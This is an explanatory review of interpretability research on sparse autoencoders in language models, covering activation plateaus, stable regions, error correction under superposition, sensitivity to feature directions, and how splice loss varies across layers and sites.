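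The plateau depends on where the perturbation starts, so it is not just a weak response by the later layers to any small perturbation. When Heimersheim and Mendel repeated the experiment from random starting points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rose immediately. They also mapped the output over the plane through three real activations and found a plateau around each.

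Lee and Heimersheim later criticized the choice of directions in two other experiments from this work, which compared different directions from the same starting point. Their criticism does not concern the plateau test, which compares different starting points under the same kind of perturbation. Heimersheim and Mendel cautioned that the result might only show that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". Training does not reward a model for keeping its output steady around a vector that no text produces.

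### What a 26-degree error should cost

A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original activation is at an angle of arccos 0.9 ≈ 26° to it. If the reconstruction has the length that minimizes squared error, that error is 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the activation's squared length. At 40°, it would be 41%. Going by the GPT-2 experiment, even a mediocre SAE's reconstructions should stay on the plateau and hardly affect the model's predictions.

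Splicing in reconstructions affects the model's predictions, so the size of the error alone can't explain the harm. Gurnee's comparison with isotropic noise showed that the error's direction also matters.

A splice is also more demanding than the perturbation Heimersheim and Mendel tested. They moved one activation in a very short text, with eleven blocks left to absorb the change. A splice normally replaces the activations at every position, often halfway through the model or later.

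"Barely" also needs a scale. Heimersheim and Mendel put the edge of a plateau where the KL divergence passed 0.5 nats, and Delisle and Tan's splices raised cross-entropy by 0.08 to 0.24 nats. The comparison is rough, but it is worrying that a splice could do all of this damage without leaving the plateau. The plateau is flat compared with the steep rise beyond it, which is a much looser standard than researchers apply to SAEs.

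### Stable regions in larger models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for the same behavior in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, A and B, and replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. At each step they measured how far the final residual stream had moved from its original value, as a fraction of how far it had moved at α = 1.

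One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". Qwen2-0.5B's top next token was "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in". As α increased, the output stayed close to its starting value, jumped, and then stayed close to its final value. For another pair, which described a cloud of either mist or dust rising from an old book, the output changed almost in proportion to α. Janiak and colleagues infer that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions separated by a sharp boundary, while similar prompts share a region.

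The inference about similar prompts is the weaker of the two. Each curve is expressed as a fraction of its own endpoint, so a straight line doesn't show whether the total change in output was small or large. The comparison also used only three pairs of each kind, and the contrast was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

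They then ran the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from English books. The jump was steeper in larger models. In models with random weights, the curves were close to straight lines. They became sharper during training, and this sharpening leveled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The transformer architecture therefore doesn't produce sharp plateaus without training. Maps of OLMo-7B's output over a plane through three activations also changed during training, from a smooth gradient to distinct regions with hard edges.

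These stable regions differ from polytopes, the pieces of activation space on which a ReLU layer is exactly linear. The layer switches to a different linear function whenever a neuron turns on or off, and a polytope can be tiny. The path between two unrelated prompts seems to cross only one stable-region boundary, but Janiak and colleagues expect many neurons to switch along the way. They did not count the switches, so the difference in size between stable regions and polytopes remains an estimate.

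They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma". This exception could matter for SAE research because the Gemma Scope SAEs are among the most widely used. However, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* finds plateaus in Gemma-2-9B when layer 2 activations are rotated without changing their length. The exception may be due to the version of Gemma or the method.

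### How the layers produce a plateau

In GPT-2 Large, plateaus form gradually across the 36 layers. If the last token's activation moves step by step from one prompt's value to another's, each later layer flattens the two plateaus further and steepens the jump between them. This effect depends mostly on the number of layers between the change and the measurement, although early layers contribute more than late ones. Some pairs of prompts produce no plateau, and their curves stay fairly straight all the way to the output.

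The MLP layers cause the plateaus. Holding every attention layer's output at its average over the whole path barely changes the curves, but doing the same to the MLP outputs removes the plateaus completely. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also attribute the effect mainly to the MLP layers, partly based on their own observations.

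LayerNorm, the step that rescales an activation before it enters a layer, is another possible cause of the plateaus, but a trained model can produce them without it. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm has almost the same plateaus as the ordinary model. That version was fine-tuned from the ordinary model, so LayerNorm may still have helped the plateaus develop during training.

The MLPs respond weakly to small changes near a real activation and strongly near the boundary of a stable region, and these effects roughly multiply from layer to layer. If each layer multiplied a small difference by 0.9 near a real activation and by 1.2 near a boundary, ten layers would multiply it by about 0.35 and 6.2 respectively, an eighteen-fold gap. Neurons also switch on or off more often per unit of distance near a stable-region boundary, so polytope boundaries seem to be closer together there.

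A perturbation is harder to suppress in a residual stream than in a plain stack of layers, because each layer only adds to the stream. The perturbation remains to the end unless a later layer writes an output that opposes it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) provides evidence that later layers do this. It compares the residual stream of an undisturbed run with that of a run with an added steering vector, a fixed direction meant to change a model's behavior. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the two streams returns toward 1, and the difference along the added vector decays exponentially.

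The cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself. Later layers add large outputs common to both runs, which makes the residual streams more alike even if the perturbation doesn't shrink. The shrinking difference along the added vector is stronger evidence, because adding the same thing to both runs can't reduce the difference between them.

### How the model treats synthetic activations

Heimersheim and Mendel's results with random starting points suggest that a model responds differently to real activations than to random ones with the same covariance. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B by measuring norm growth, which is the length of an activation after one or more layers divided by its length before them.

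If a layer adds u to an activation x, the new squared length is

‖x + u‖² = ‖x‖² + 2xᵀu + ‖u‖².

In a space with thousands of dimensions, an unrelated u would be almost perpendicular to x, so the middle term, 2xᵀu, would be close to zero and the activation would grow. The activation shrinks only if xᵀu is below −½‖u‖², meaning the layer's output u points substantially against the activation x.

The norms of natural activations generally grew moderately. Those of synthetic activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, tended to shrink at many layers. Finlayson and colleagues used norm growth alone to tell the two apart and scored the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation has higher norm growth than a randomly chosen synthetic one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

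| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 16 | Layer 21 | Layer 26 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.981 | 0.869 | 0.555 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.808 | 0.947 | 0.997 | 0.935 | 0.742 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.621 | 0.690 | 0.830 | 0.965 | 0.836 |

How well norm growth works as a test depends on the layer, and the best layer differs between models. Its highest score at any listed layer was 0.983 for Llama, 0.997 for OLMo and 0.965 for Qwen, but at Qwen's layer 36 it scored 0.478, which is about chance.

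Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations at one layer and followed them through the next layers. The norm growth of these activations gradually approached that of natural activations, which the researchers interpret as the model moving them toward more natural regions. That would fit the shrinking push in *Detecting the Disturbance*, but the evidence is indirect, since two activations can grow at the same rate and have little else in common.

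They also turned one activation toward another at a steady rate and measured how fast the output several layers later moved. Between two natural activations, the output moved slowly near each end and fast in between, as expected if a boundary separates two stable regions. Pairs of covariance-matched synthetic activations generally lacked this peak in speed. The height of the peak distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.984.

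This doesn't fully match the results from GPT-2 small, where random starting points had no plateau. In the newer models, synthetic activations do lie in a region where the output changes slowly, but they tend to share one region instead of having separate ones. The two experiments used different models and measured different things, so they may not conflict, but it is too simple to summarize them as showing that only real activations have plateaus.

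A steering experiment links the regions to behavior. Adding a steering vector at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B can switch its next token from English to Chinese. Finlayson and colleagues compared the best fixed strength with strengths chosen separately for each activation, to move it to where the output changed most slowly in the neighboring region. On held-out web text, choosing the strength for each activation raised the share of next tokens in Chinese from 74.8% to 77.9% and lowered the share clearly not in Chinese from 8.2% to 6.6%. The improvement is modest, but they chose almost every strength from the geometry alone, without checking the output language.

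The synthetic activations give SAE researchers a reason to be cautious about covariance-matched baselines. A vector can have the same variance as real activations in every direction, yet the model can still handle it differently. Lee and Heimersheim's mixtures are safer because they add random differences to a real activation instead of replacing it.

### Interference as a possible cause

The main theoretical explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French", that the model represents as a direction in its activations. More than 768 directions can't all be perpendicular in a 768-dimensional space, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

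Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 in absolute value. If 60 features are active with a strength of 1, their contributions to the reading of an inactive feature partly cancel, but typically still add up to about √60 × 0.036 = 0.28, when the correct reading is 0.

A layer that computes from noisy feature readings passes the errors on to the next layer. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show that this interference could grow exponentially with depth in a simple construction. If each layer doubled it, interference of 0.05 would reach 1.6 after five layers and be larger than the feature values. To prevent this, they put an error-correction layer after each computing layer. They prove that a single MLP layer can shrink sufficiently small interference by a large factor, and that a network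 of width d can then carry out long logical computations on roughly d^1.5 features at a time.

Correction is possible because their features are binary. A reading of 0.1 was probably meant to be 0, and a reading of 0.9 was probably meant to be 1. For one feature with reading z, two ReLU neurons can do the rounding:

r(z) = [ReLU(z − 0.3) − ReLU(z − 0.7)] / 0.4.

This gives 0 for any reading below 0.3 and 1 for any reading above 0.7, and rises steadily from 0 to 1 in between. The actual construction must be more complex, because there are more features than neurons and each neuron has to help compute many features.

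Heimersheim and Mendel suppose that a real activation contains around 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. A network with these correction layers would have plateaus. Much as the commenter on Gurnee's post proposed, the layers would filter out a random perturbation until it was large enough to cross the thresholds, and the output would then change abruptly.

Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" for such a mechanism. Their proofs cover fully connected networks with sparse binary features, and they acknowledge that real models may use continuous or dense features. Their networks also have no residual stream, so a correction layer can output a cleaned-up copy of its input. In a transformer, the layer would have to cancel the interference by adding its negative to the stream.

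### The objection that no special theory is needed

In the comments on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, a reader argued that their results should hold for almost any good model, even one without superposition. A model that predicts text well must respond similarly to inputs that differ in unimportant ways. Suppose it answers the same exam question after several different sets of worked examples. The activations will be close but not identical, and the answer should stay the same, so the output has to be fairly flat around those activations, though it need not be around a random vector.

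The objection also explains the effect of direction, since a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to every direction the model reads information from. This explanation assumes that features are linear, but it doesn't depend on interference or correction.

Heimersheim agreed that the results could not show whether the model uses superposition, but said the argument explains only why a good model should be insensitive to small perturbations, not how it achieves this. He doubted that the answer stays the same only because the top token has a large lead, since KL divergence would still register the changes in probability. The final conversion to probabilities could also hide the changes, but the difference between real and random directions disappeared when he perturbed the 12th layer instead of the 2nd, which suggests that the layers in between produce it. The remaining possibility was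 that those layers shrink the perturbation, which he thought would require some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind in the theory.

Later work supports the reply on this point. Plateaus in GPT-2 Large sharpen layer by layer and depend on the MLPs, and an added vector fades from the residual stream. The straight curves in untrained models are consistent with both accounts, since training could create plateaus either because good predictions require them or because computing in superposition does. Both accounts could also be true, since pressure to predict well could lead a model to learn to suppress small changes by rounding.

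Evidence that models suppress mixtures of features more than single features would favor the superposition account, and *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* reports signs of this in six models. But the paper acknowledges that the plateaus might reflect general learned robustness. They might also arise because real activations lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, called a manifold, and later layers move slightly displaced activations back to it. It is fairly well established that later layers dampen small perturbations, but much less well established that interference is the reason.

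### Which reconstruction errors the model could repair

If models do something like rounding, two SAE errors of equal length could have very different consequences. Suppose a feature's true value is 1 and the SAE shrinks it to 0.8. Then r(z) repairs the error completely. Now suppose that on another token, a feature's true value is 0.8 and the SAE mistakenly adds a different feature at 0.2. This error is also harmless, because r(z) removes the added feature.

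If the SAE drops a feature whose reading should be 1, the later layers receive a 0, which is an ordinary value, so the correction has nothing to act on. It may even remove faint traces of the feature left in other directions. The error is longer than in the other two cases, but its length is only part of the problem. A hundred readings that are each off by 0.1, along nearly perpendicular directions, have about the same total squared error as one missing feature, but in this picture only the missing feature would change the output.

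That would fit the experiment in which SAE errors carried information about whether a verb should be singular or plural. It would also explain why splicing in a reconstruction raises the loss despite the plateaus, since sparsity forces an SAE to leave some things out altogether. But real features may not be binary, and Lee and Heimersheim found that SAE errors at layer 6 behaved on average much like covariance-matched noise. How much of the added loss comes from omissions is therefore unknown.

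The stable regions also raise the possibility that a minority of tokens cause most of the average loss. Their reconstructions would cross a region boundary and change the prediction sharply, while the other reconstructions would stay in the original activation's region. Gurnee's histograms are evidence against this fully explaining the gap in KL divergence between SAE errors and isotropic errors, because the whole distribution had shifted.

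A direct test would move each activation toward and then past its own reconstruction, recording where the output jumps. Lee and Heimersheim did roughly this at one layer of GPT-2 small, but relied mainly on averages over tokens. Related experiments, also in GPT-2, used synthetic activations built from SAE directions. No one seems to have published this test for the larger models in which Janiak et al. and Finlayson et al. found distinct regions.

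Most of the plateau experiments also perturb only one token's activation. In a full splice, attention layers bring in errors from every earlier position while the MLPs dampen the error at the current one. It is an open question whether a plateau that extends to 40° for one token is much narrower when all the tokens are perturbed together.

Norm growth would be an easy additional test, since it requires only the lengths of activations before and after a few layers. If reconstructions shrank at layers where natural activations grow, the model would be processing them like synthetic vectors, even if splicing them in raised the loss only slightly.

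## Which directions change the output most

If later layers remove small disturbances and pass on large ones, changing an activation along a direction the model uses should affect the output more than a change of the same size spread over many directions. An SAE's dictionary lists candidates for such directions. Whether the model is unusually sensitive to them matters for splicing, because leaving out a feature causes an error along that feature's direction.

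### Removing and strengthening single features

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each dictionary direction, he took tokens on which it was active and multiplied its activation by 0 (ablation) or by 2 (doubling). He then ran the rest of the model and recorded the average rise in loss. For comparison, he made other changes with the same norm as each ablation, including random ones.

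Ablation did far more damage than the other changes, including doubling, and Lindsey concluded that the dictionary directions are "high-leverage 'levers'" on the model's output. The result is preliminary, and Anthropic asked readers to treat it like a colleague's remark at a lab meeting. Lindsey also called isotropic noise a weak baseline, for much the same reason Gurnee did.

The quadratic formula for KL divergence, ½δᵀFδ, gives the same value for ablating a feature as for doubling it, because the two move the activation equally far in opposite directions. The gradient term in the loss does change sign, so ablation would increase the loss more than doubling if making features slightly stronger generally improved predictions, but training should already have made most improvements that easy. Saturation could also explain a larger increase from ablation. The rounding function r(z) from the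 theory of error correction returns 1 for readings of both 1 and 2, so doubling the feature would change nothing, while ablating it would change the result from 1 to 0.

Another of Lindsey's results fits the rounding picture less well. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports that he found weakening a feature changed the output almost as much as ablating it, whereas r(z) would fully repair a mild weakening. Either the experiment weakened features well past any threshold for repair, or later layers are worse at repairing weakened features than the rounding picture implies.

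Features also differ in how much removing them changes the output. Picozzi set single entries of a TopK SAE to zero at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, for 303 combinations of feature and text, and measured the KL divergence. Ranking the removals by the size of the entry gave a correlation of 0.896 with the measured ranking, and ranking them by ½δᵀFδ, which also depends on the direction and the context, gave 0.997. The quadratic formula therefore seems good enough to identify which single features change the output most when removed. But it gives the same value for doubling an entry as for removing it, so it doesn't explain why removal does more damage than doubling.

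### Sparser and end-to-end dictionaries

Lee and Heimersheim's pushes along inactive dictionary directions always changed the output more than isotropic noise did. They also compared these pushes with covariance-matched mixtures, and found that some dictionaries' directions had more effect than the mixtures and others less. Much of the dictionary directions' advantage over isotropic noise could therefore come from pointing where activations vary, as Lindsey had suspected.

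Directions from sparser SAEs changed the output more, both for ordinary SAEs and for the two end-to-end kinds. This may be because an SAE that can use only a few directions per token learns the ones that matter most to the model. But it also has to reconstruct the same activation from fewer directions, which favors directions along the highest-variance components. Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that this alone might produce the pattern.

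They had expected the directions of end-to-end SAEs to change the output most, because these SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions. But among SAEs with about 30 active directions per token, the end-to-end SAE trained only on the output had the directions with the least effect. The ordinary SAE's directions had the most effect for short pushes, though the gap between it and the other end-to-end SAE shrank as the pushes got longer. Comparing at equal sparsity may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active directions.

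Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end directions do worse because they are closer to isotropic. The test also differs from end-to-end training, which optimizes the dictionary to reproduce the output when the right directions are active together. The test adds a single direction to an unrelated text, so a direction that is essential alongside the ones it usually appears with could have little effect by itself.

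### Activations assembled from dictionary directions

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues) tested whether combinations of dictionary directions behave like real activations. Using ten-token texts, the researchers pushed the last token's activation at layer 1 of GPT-2 small toward a target in steps of length 0.5. They recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest. An earlier step means the model is more sensitive to the push.

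Some targets were real activations from other texts, some were covariance-matched random vectors, and the rest were synthetic. The researchers made unstructured synthetic activations by encoding the original activation and replacing each active direction with another that is active about as often, at the same strength. For structured ones, they also chose the new directions so that their angles to the strongest direction matched those in the original.

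| Target | Step of steepest change | Steepest change as a share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 52% |
| Structured synthetic | 43.5 | 56% |
| Unstructured synthetic | 49.6 | 57% |
| Covariance-matched random | 52.5 | 65% |

By the step numbers, structured activations behave much more like real activations than unstructured ones do. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents", meaning an arbitrary collection of dictionary directions.

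The last column weakens that conclusion. Structured targets were closer to the original activation than unstructured ones, so a push of a given length covered more of the distance to them. As a share of that distance, the steepest change in output came barely earlier for structured targets than for unstructured ones. For synthetic activations made from directions picked entirely at random, it came at 55%, slightly earlier than for either. The output still changed sooner on the way to any of these combinations than on the way to a covariance-matched random vector, so the dictionary directions seem to capture something that the covariance misses.

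When Giglemiani and colleagues pushed different activations toward random vectors, the real activations had the widest plateaus. Synthetic structured activations had plateaus about as weak as those of random vectors, and synthetic unstructured activations had even weaker ones. Realistic strengths and plausible angles are therefore not enough to produce a plateau, at least at this layer of GPT-2. This is less of a concern for splicing, because the directions in a reconstruction come from a single real activation and so belong together.

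### One direction against a mixture of two

In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel conjectured that a push along a single feature should leave a plateau sooner than an equally long push spread over several features. They noted that Lindsey had not compared single dictionary directions with combinations of them. Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim made this kind of comparison in June 2026, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

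They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For 30 five-token pieces of web text, they took the last token's activation at layer 2, turned it toward a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest turn at which the median movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement the weaker direction could cause, so both were certain to reach it.

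Their main candidates for features were contrastive directions. For example, they got a gender direction by averaging the activations for sentences such as "He ran home" and subtracting the average for matching sentences such as "She ran home". They made 33 directions for concepts such as wealth and tense and for natural and programming languages, then used the 318 pairs of directions that were nearly perpendicular. Mixing two directions gave sensible results. Turning an activation toward both poverty and femininity made the model continue a neutral prompt with a story about a homeless woman.

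#### Fitting the superellipse

A mixture of perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ has the form

cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂,

where φ runs from 0° (only d₁) to 90° (only d₂). Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for d₁ and d₂ alone, and α the angle for the mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

The first fraction is the amount of d₁ in the push divided by the amount that would break the plateau without any d₂. The second is the same ratio for d₂, with the roles swapped. The two fractions trace part of a superellipse when plotted against each other. The curve is a quarter circle at p = 2, and as p grows it bulges outward and approaches the corner of a square.

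If d₁ and d₂ are equally sensitive and p is 2, only the total length of the push matters, not how it is split between them. If p is infinite, each direction has its own threshold, and the plateau ends only when the push along one direction crosses that direction's threshold. A mixed push then has to be longer than a push along a single direction to end the plateau, because only part of its length counts toward either threshold. A p above 2 therefore means the model is more sensitive to the single directions than to their mixtures.

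For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, φ is 45° and the equation reduces to

sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

The ratio is 1 at p = 2, about 1.05 at p = 2.3, 1.12 at p = 3 and 1.41 at infinite p.

An exponent of 2 also limits how many directions the output can be especially sensitive to. The response then depends on a quadratic form, like δᵀFδ, which has no more independent axes than the activation has dimensions. In a plane, a quadratic response has either one most sensitive axis or none, so it can't peak separately along three feature directions. Likewise, a model with many more features than dimensions can't have a separate peak for each feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that error correction that protects individual features therefore requires an exponent above 2.

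#### What they measured

The last column of this table applies the formula for an equal mixture to each median exponent.

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Most active SAE directions | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
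| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The MELBO method searches for the directions that most affect a later layer. Each random difference is the average of 30 differences between activations from unrelated texts.

Variance is unlikely to explain the higher exponents, since even the principal components in the controls have an exponent of about 2. High variance could explain why the SAE's dictionary directions are sensitive, but it doesn't seem to explain why they are more sensitive than their mixtures.

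The contrastive result is fairly robust. It also holds in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the layer, the threshold, the type of text or the measure of the response was changed, including to KL divergence. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

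The SAE result is based on much less evidence. It comes from one Gemma Scope SAE at one layer, and from the 33 directions most active on a sample of web text. These directions may be unlike most of the roughly 16,000 in the dictionary. Its smaller excess over 2 may also be partly due to chance, since its interval overlaps with the one for contrastive directions.

### How much the difference matters

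A 5% difference is small. If a single direction breaks the plateau at 20°, an equal mixture breaks it at about 21°.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent may be higher, because the directions they used only approximate the model's features. They checked this in a toy network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. The true feature directions, known in this network, had exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, close to those in the language models. The toy network has only two layers, binary features and an unusual activation function, so they do not rely much on the exact values.

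A direction with a high exponent isn't necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximize the exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

The exponent also doesn't measure how sensitive a direction is compared with others, because the formula divides each push by that direction's own breaking point. Measured by KL divergence, the most responsive directions in the study were up to about 70 times as responsive as the least. Knowing which direction an error lies along helps predict its damage much more than knowing whether it is a single direction or a mixture of two.

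### What this suggests about missing features

None of these experiments measures the damage from features that an SAE leaves out, so applying them to splicing requires some inference. Leaving out an active feature changes the activation in the same way as ablating it. Lindsey found that ablation did more damage than other changes of the same length, so omissions may do more harm than errors that add something. But he could only ablate features his SAE had found. The features an SAE misses are probably rarer or weaker, and the model may be less sensitive to them.

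Omitting a feature also concentrates the error in one direction. If the formula for two directions extends to k equally sensitive, perpendicular ones, an error spread evenly over all of them has to be k^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as an error along one of them to break the plateau. For 100 directions and the measured exponent, p = 2.3, the factor is 1.35. It would be 10 if every direction had its own independent threshold. The measurement supports only a mild version of the idea that later layers filter out errors spread thinly over many features. Even this is an extrapolation, because the experiments used pairs of directions and turned activations toward them rather than removing a feature.

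How much omitting a feature harms the output also depends on the text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, that both respond to mentions of green and look alike by the usual descriptions. When the prompt asked for the color of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second left it unchanged. The second feature seems to be about hex codes, which specify colors on web pages. When the prompt asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. Omitting the hex feature from a dictionary would presumably not affect the answer about grass but would make the model give the wrong code for green.

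## How the loss depends on layer, site and the number of splices

Splicing in a reconstruction adds more loss at some layers than at others, and usually more in the residual stream than at the output of a single attention or MLP layer. The total added loss is harder to predict with several splices in the same run, because every SAE after the first receives activations that earlier splices have changed.

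### One layer at a time in GPT-2 small

Joseph Bloom published the loss for a splice at each layer of GPT-2 small in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). He trained all the SAEs, which Gurnee later tested, with the same settings on 300 million tokens of web text. Each has about 25,000 directions. The original model's loss was about 3.3 nats.

| Layer | Variance missed | L0 | Spliced loss (nats) |
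|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85% | 12.2 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 1.63% | 14.7 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.93% | 18.8 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 3.03% | 25.8 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 4.23% | 33.1 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 5.10% | 43.6 | 3.45 |
| 6 | 6.10% | 49.7 | 3.44 |
| 7 | 6.92% | 57.3 | 3.45 |
| 8 | 7.43% | 65.5 | 3.45 |
| 9 | 7.95% | 71.1 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 8.88% | 53.8 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 6.70% | 59.2 | 3.57 |

The loss jumps at layer 3, stays near 3.45 up to layer 9 and rises again in the last two layers. Bloom gives the original loss to only one decimal place, so the loss added by each splice is uncertain by about 0.05 nats, but this doesn't affect the differences between layers.

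The SAEs' accuracy explains only part of the pattern. Between layers 4 and 9, the share of variance missed nearly doubles, but the loss barely changes. The SAE at layer 11 misses less variance than the one at layer 10 but adds more loss. The SAE at layer 3 misses well under half as much variance as the one at layer 9 but adds slightly more loss, so each percentage point of missed variance adds about three times as much loss at layer 3.

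### Why one layer costs more than another

For small errors, the formula ½δᵀFδ separates the cost into factors:

splice cost ≈ ½ × V × u × s.

Here V is the variance of the activations at that layer, and u is the fraction of that variance the SAE leaves unexplained, so V × u is the mean squared length of the error. s is the output's sensitivity to changes in the direction of the SAE's errors.

In Bloom's table, layer 3 has a smaller u than layer 9. Its V is probably smaller too, because GPT-2's activations get longer as each block adds to the residual stream. A higher s is therefore the likely reason for the added loss at layer 3. This inference is rough, because massive activations can dominate the variance at some layers and not at others.

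The sensitivity s depends on whether the later layers damp an error, as the MLP layers do on a plateau, or amplify it. A splice near the end of the model leaves few layers to damp the error, which may be why splicing at layers 10 and 11 increases the loss most. The sensitivity also depends on the directions of the SAE's errors, and in Gurnee's test of these SAEs, the ratio of damage from SAE errors to damage from random errors varied between layers.

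The quality of the dictionary affects both u and s, and Bloom's uniform settings affected the layers differently. Squared error grows with the square of an activation's length, while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it. A fixed penalty weight therefore enforces sparsity less strongly where activations are long, which helps explain why L0 climbs from 12 to 71. If the later SAEs had L0 as low as the early ones, they would presumably have explained even less of the variance. At layers 0 to 3, 14% to 20% of the directions were never active, partly because of a bug in the code meant to revive them, while nearly all were active from layer 5 onward. Unused directions might have raised the loss at layer 3, but layers 0 to 2 had at least as many and their loss rose little.

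He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of poor training in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 directions and a target L0 of 80 or 160. At the attention output of layer 2, the larger dictionary explained unusually little variance at both L0 targets. A larger dictionary can always match a smaller one by leaving its extra directions unused, so this drop points to training rather than the layer itself. He and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionary had split stable features into narrower, less consistent ones.

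They also found an early dip in Qwen that resembles GPT-2's. Splices at the first two layers preserved most of the model's performance, splices at layers 2 to 4 preserved much less, and splices at later layers gradually did better. The dip appeared both in the residual stream and at the MLP outputs. He and colleagues suggest that these layers mix features more strongly. Massive activations could be another cause, since early MLP layers write them into the residual stream. That would explain the dip at both sites and perhaps the jump in GPT-2. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

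Some models have no such dip. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) evaluated SAEs at roughly evenly spaced layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found that performance varied smoothly with depth at all three sites.

### What a splice replaces at each site

A splice in the residual stream replaces the whole running sum, while a splice at an MLP or attention output replaces only one term of it. If a residual-stream SAE has no direction for something the third block added, layers after the splice can no longer get it from the stream, even if the splice is ten blocks after the third.

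Whether the SAE replaces the residual stream or an MLP layer's output, the later layers receive the original stream plus an error, so any difference in the loss increase must come from the error's size and direction. Suppose the stream has a variance of 100, one MLP layer's output has a variance of 4, and an SAE at each site fails to reconstruct 10% of the variance. The mean squared errors are then 10 and 0.4. If the output is equally sensitive to both errors, the residual-stream splice raises the loss 25 times as much, although the two SAEs explain the same share of variance. An attention splice differs slightly because the MLP layer in the same block also receives the altered stream.

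Lieberum and colleagues explain their results in essentially this way. They measured the rise in loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, the rise was consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for SAEs at the other two sites, while the fraction of variance unexplained was about the same at all three. The dictionaries available at every layer and site had about 16,000 or 65,000 directions in the 2B model, and about 16,000 or 131,000 in the 9B model. The three Gated SAEs compared earlier for the older Gemma-7B followed the same pattern.

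McDougall and colleagues found the same difference between sites in Gemma 3. For every layer and site, they released SAEs with 16,000 or 256,000 directions and a target L0 of 10 or 100. At four depths, between a quarter and 85% of the way through each model, they added SAEs with a target L0 of 50 or 150 and residual-stream dictionaries of up to a million directions. In the 1B model's residual stream, a higher L0 and a wider dictionary each improved fidelity, so a comparison between layers or sites has to hold L0 and dictionary width constant.

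Layers can differ in how hard they are to reconstruct even when their SAEs have the same L0. When McDougall and colleagues let dictionaries spanning several layers distribute their active directions freely, the number per layer rose through most of the network and fell near the end. L0 in Bloom's SAEs follows a similar path, which the fixed penalty could partly explain. That explanation is less likely for Gemma 3, where the researchers scaled each layer's activations separately. Some layers may have more to represent than others, and would then show a higher loss at any L0 common to all layers.

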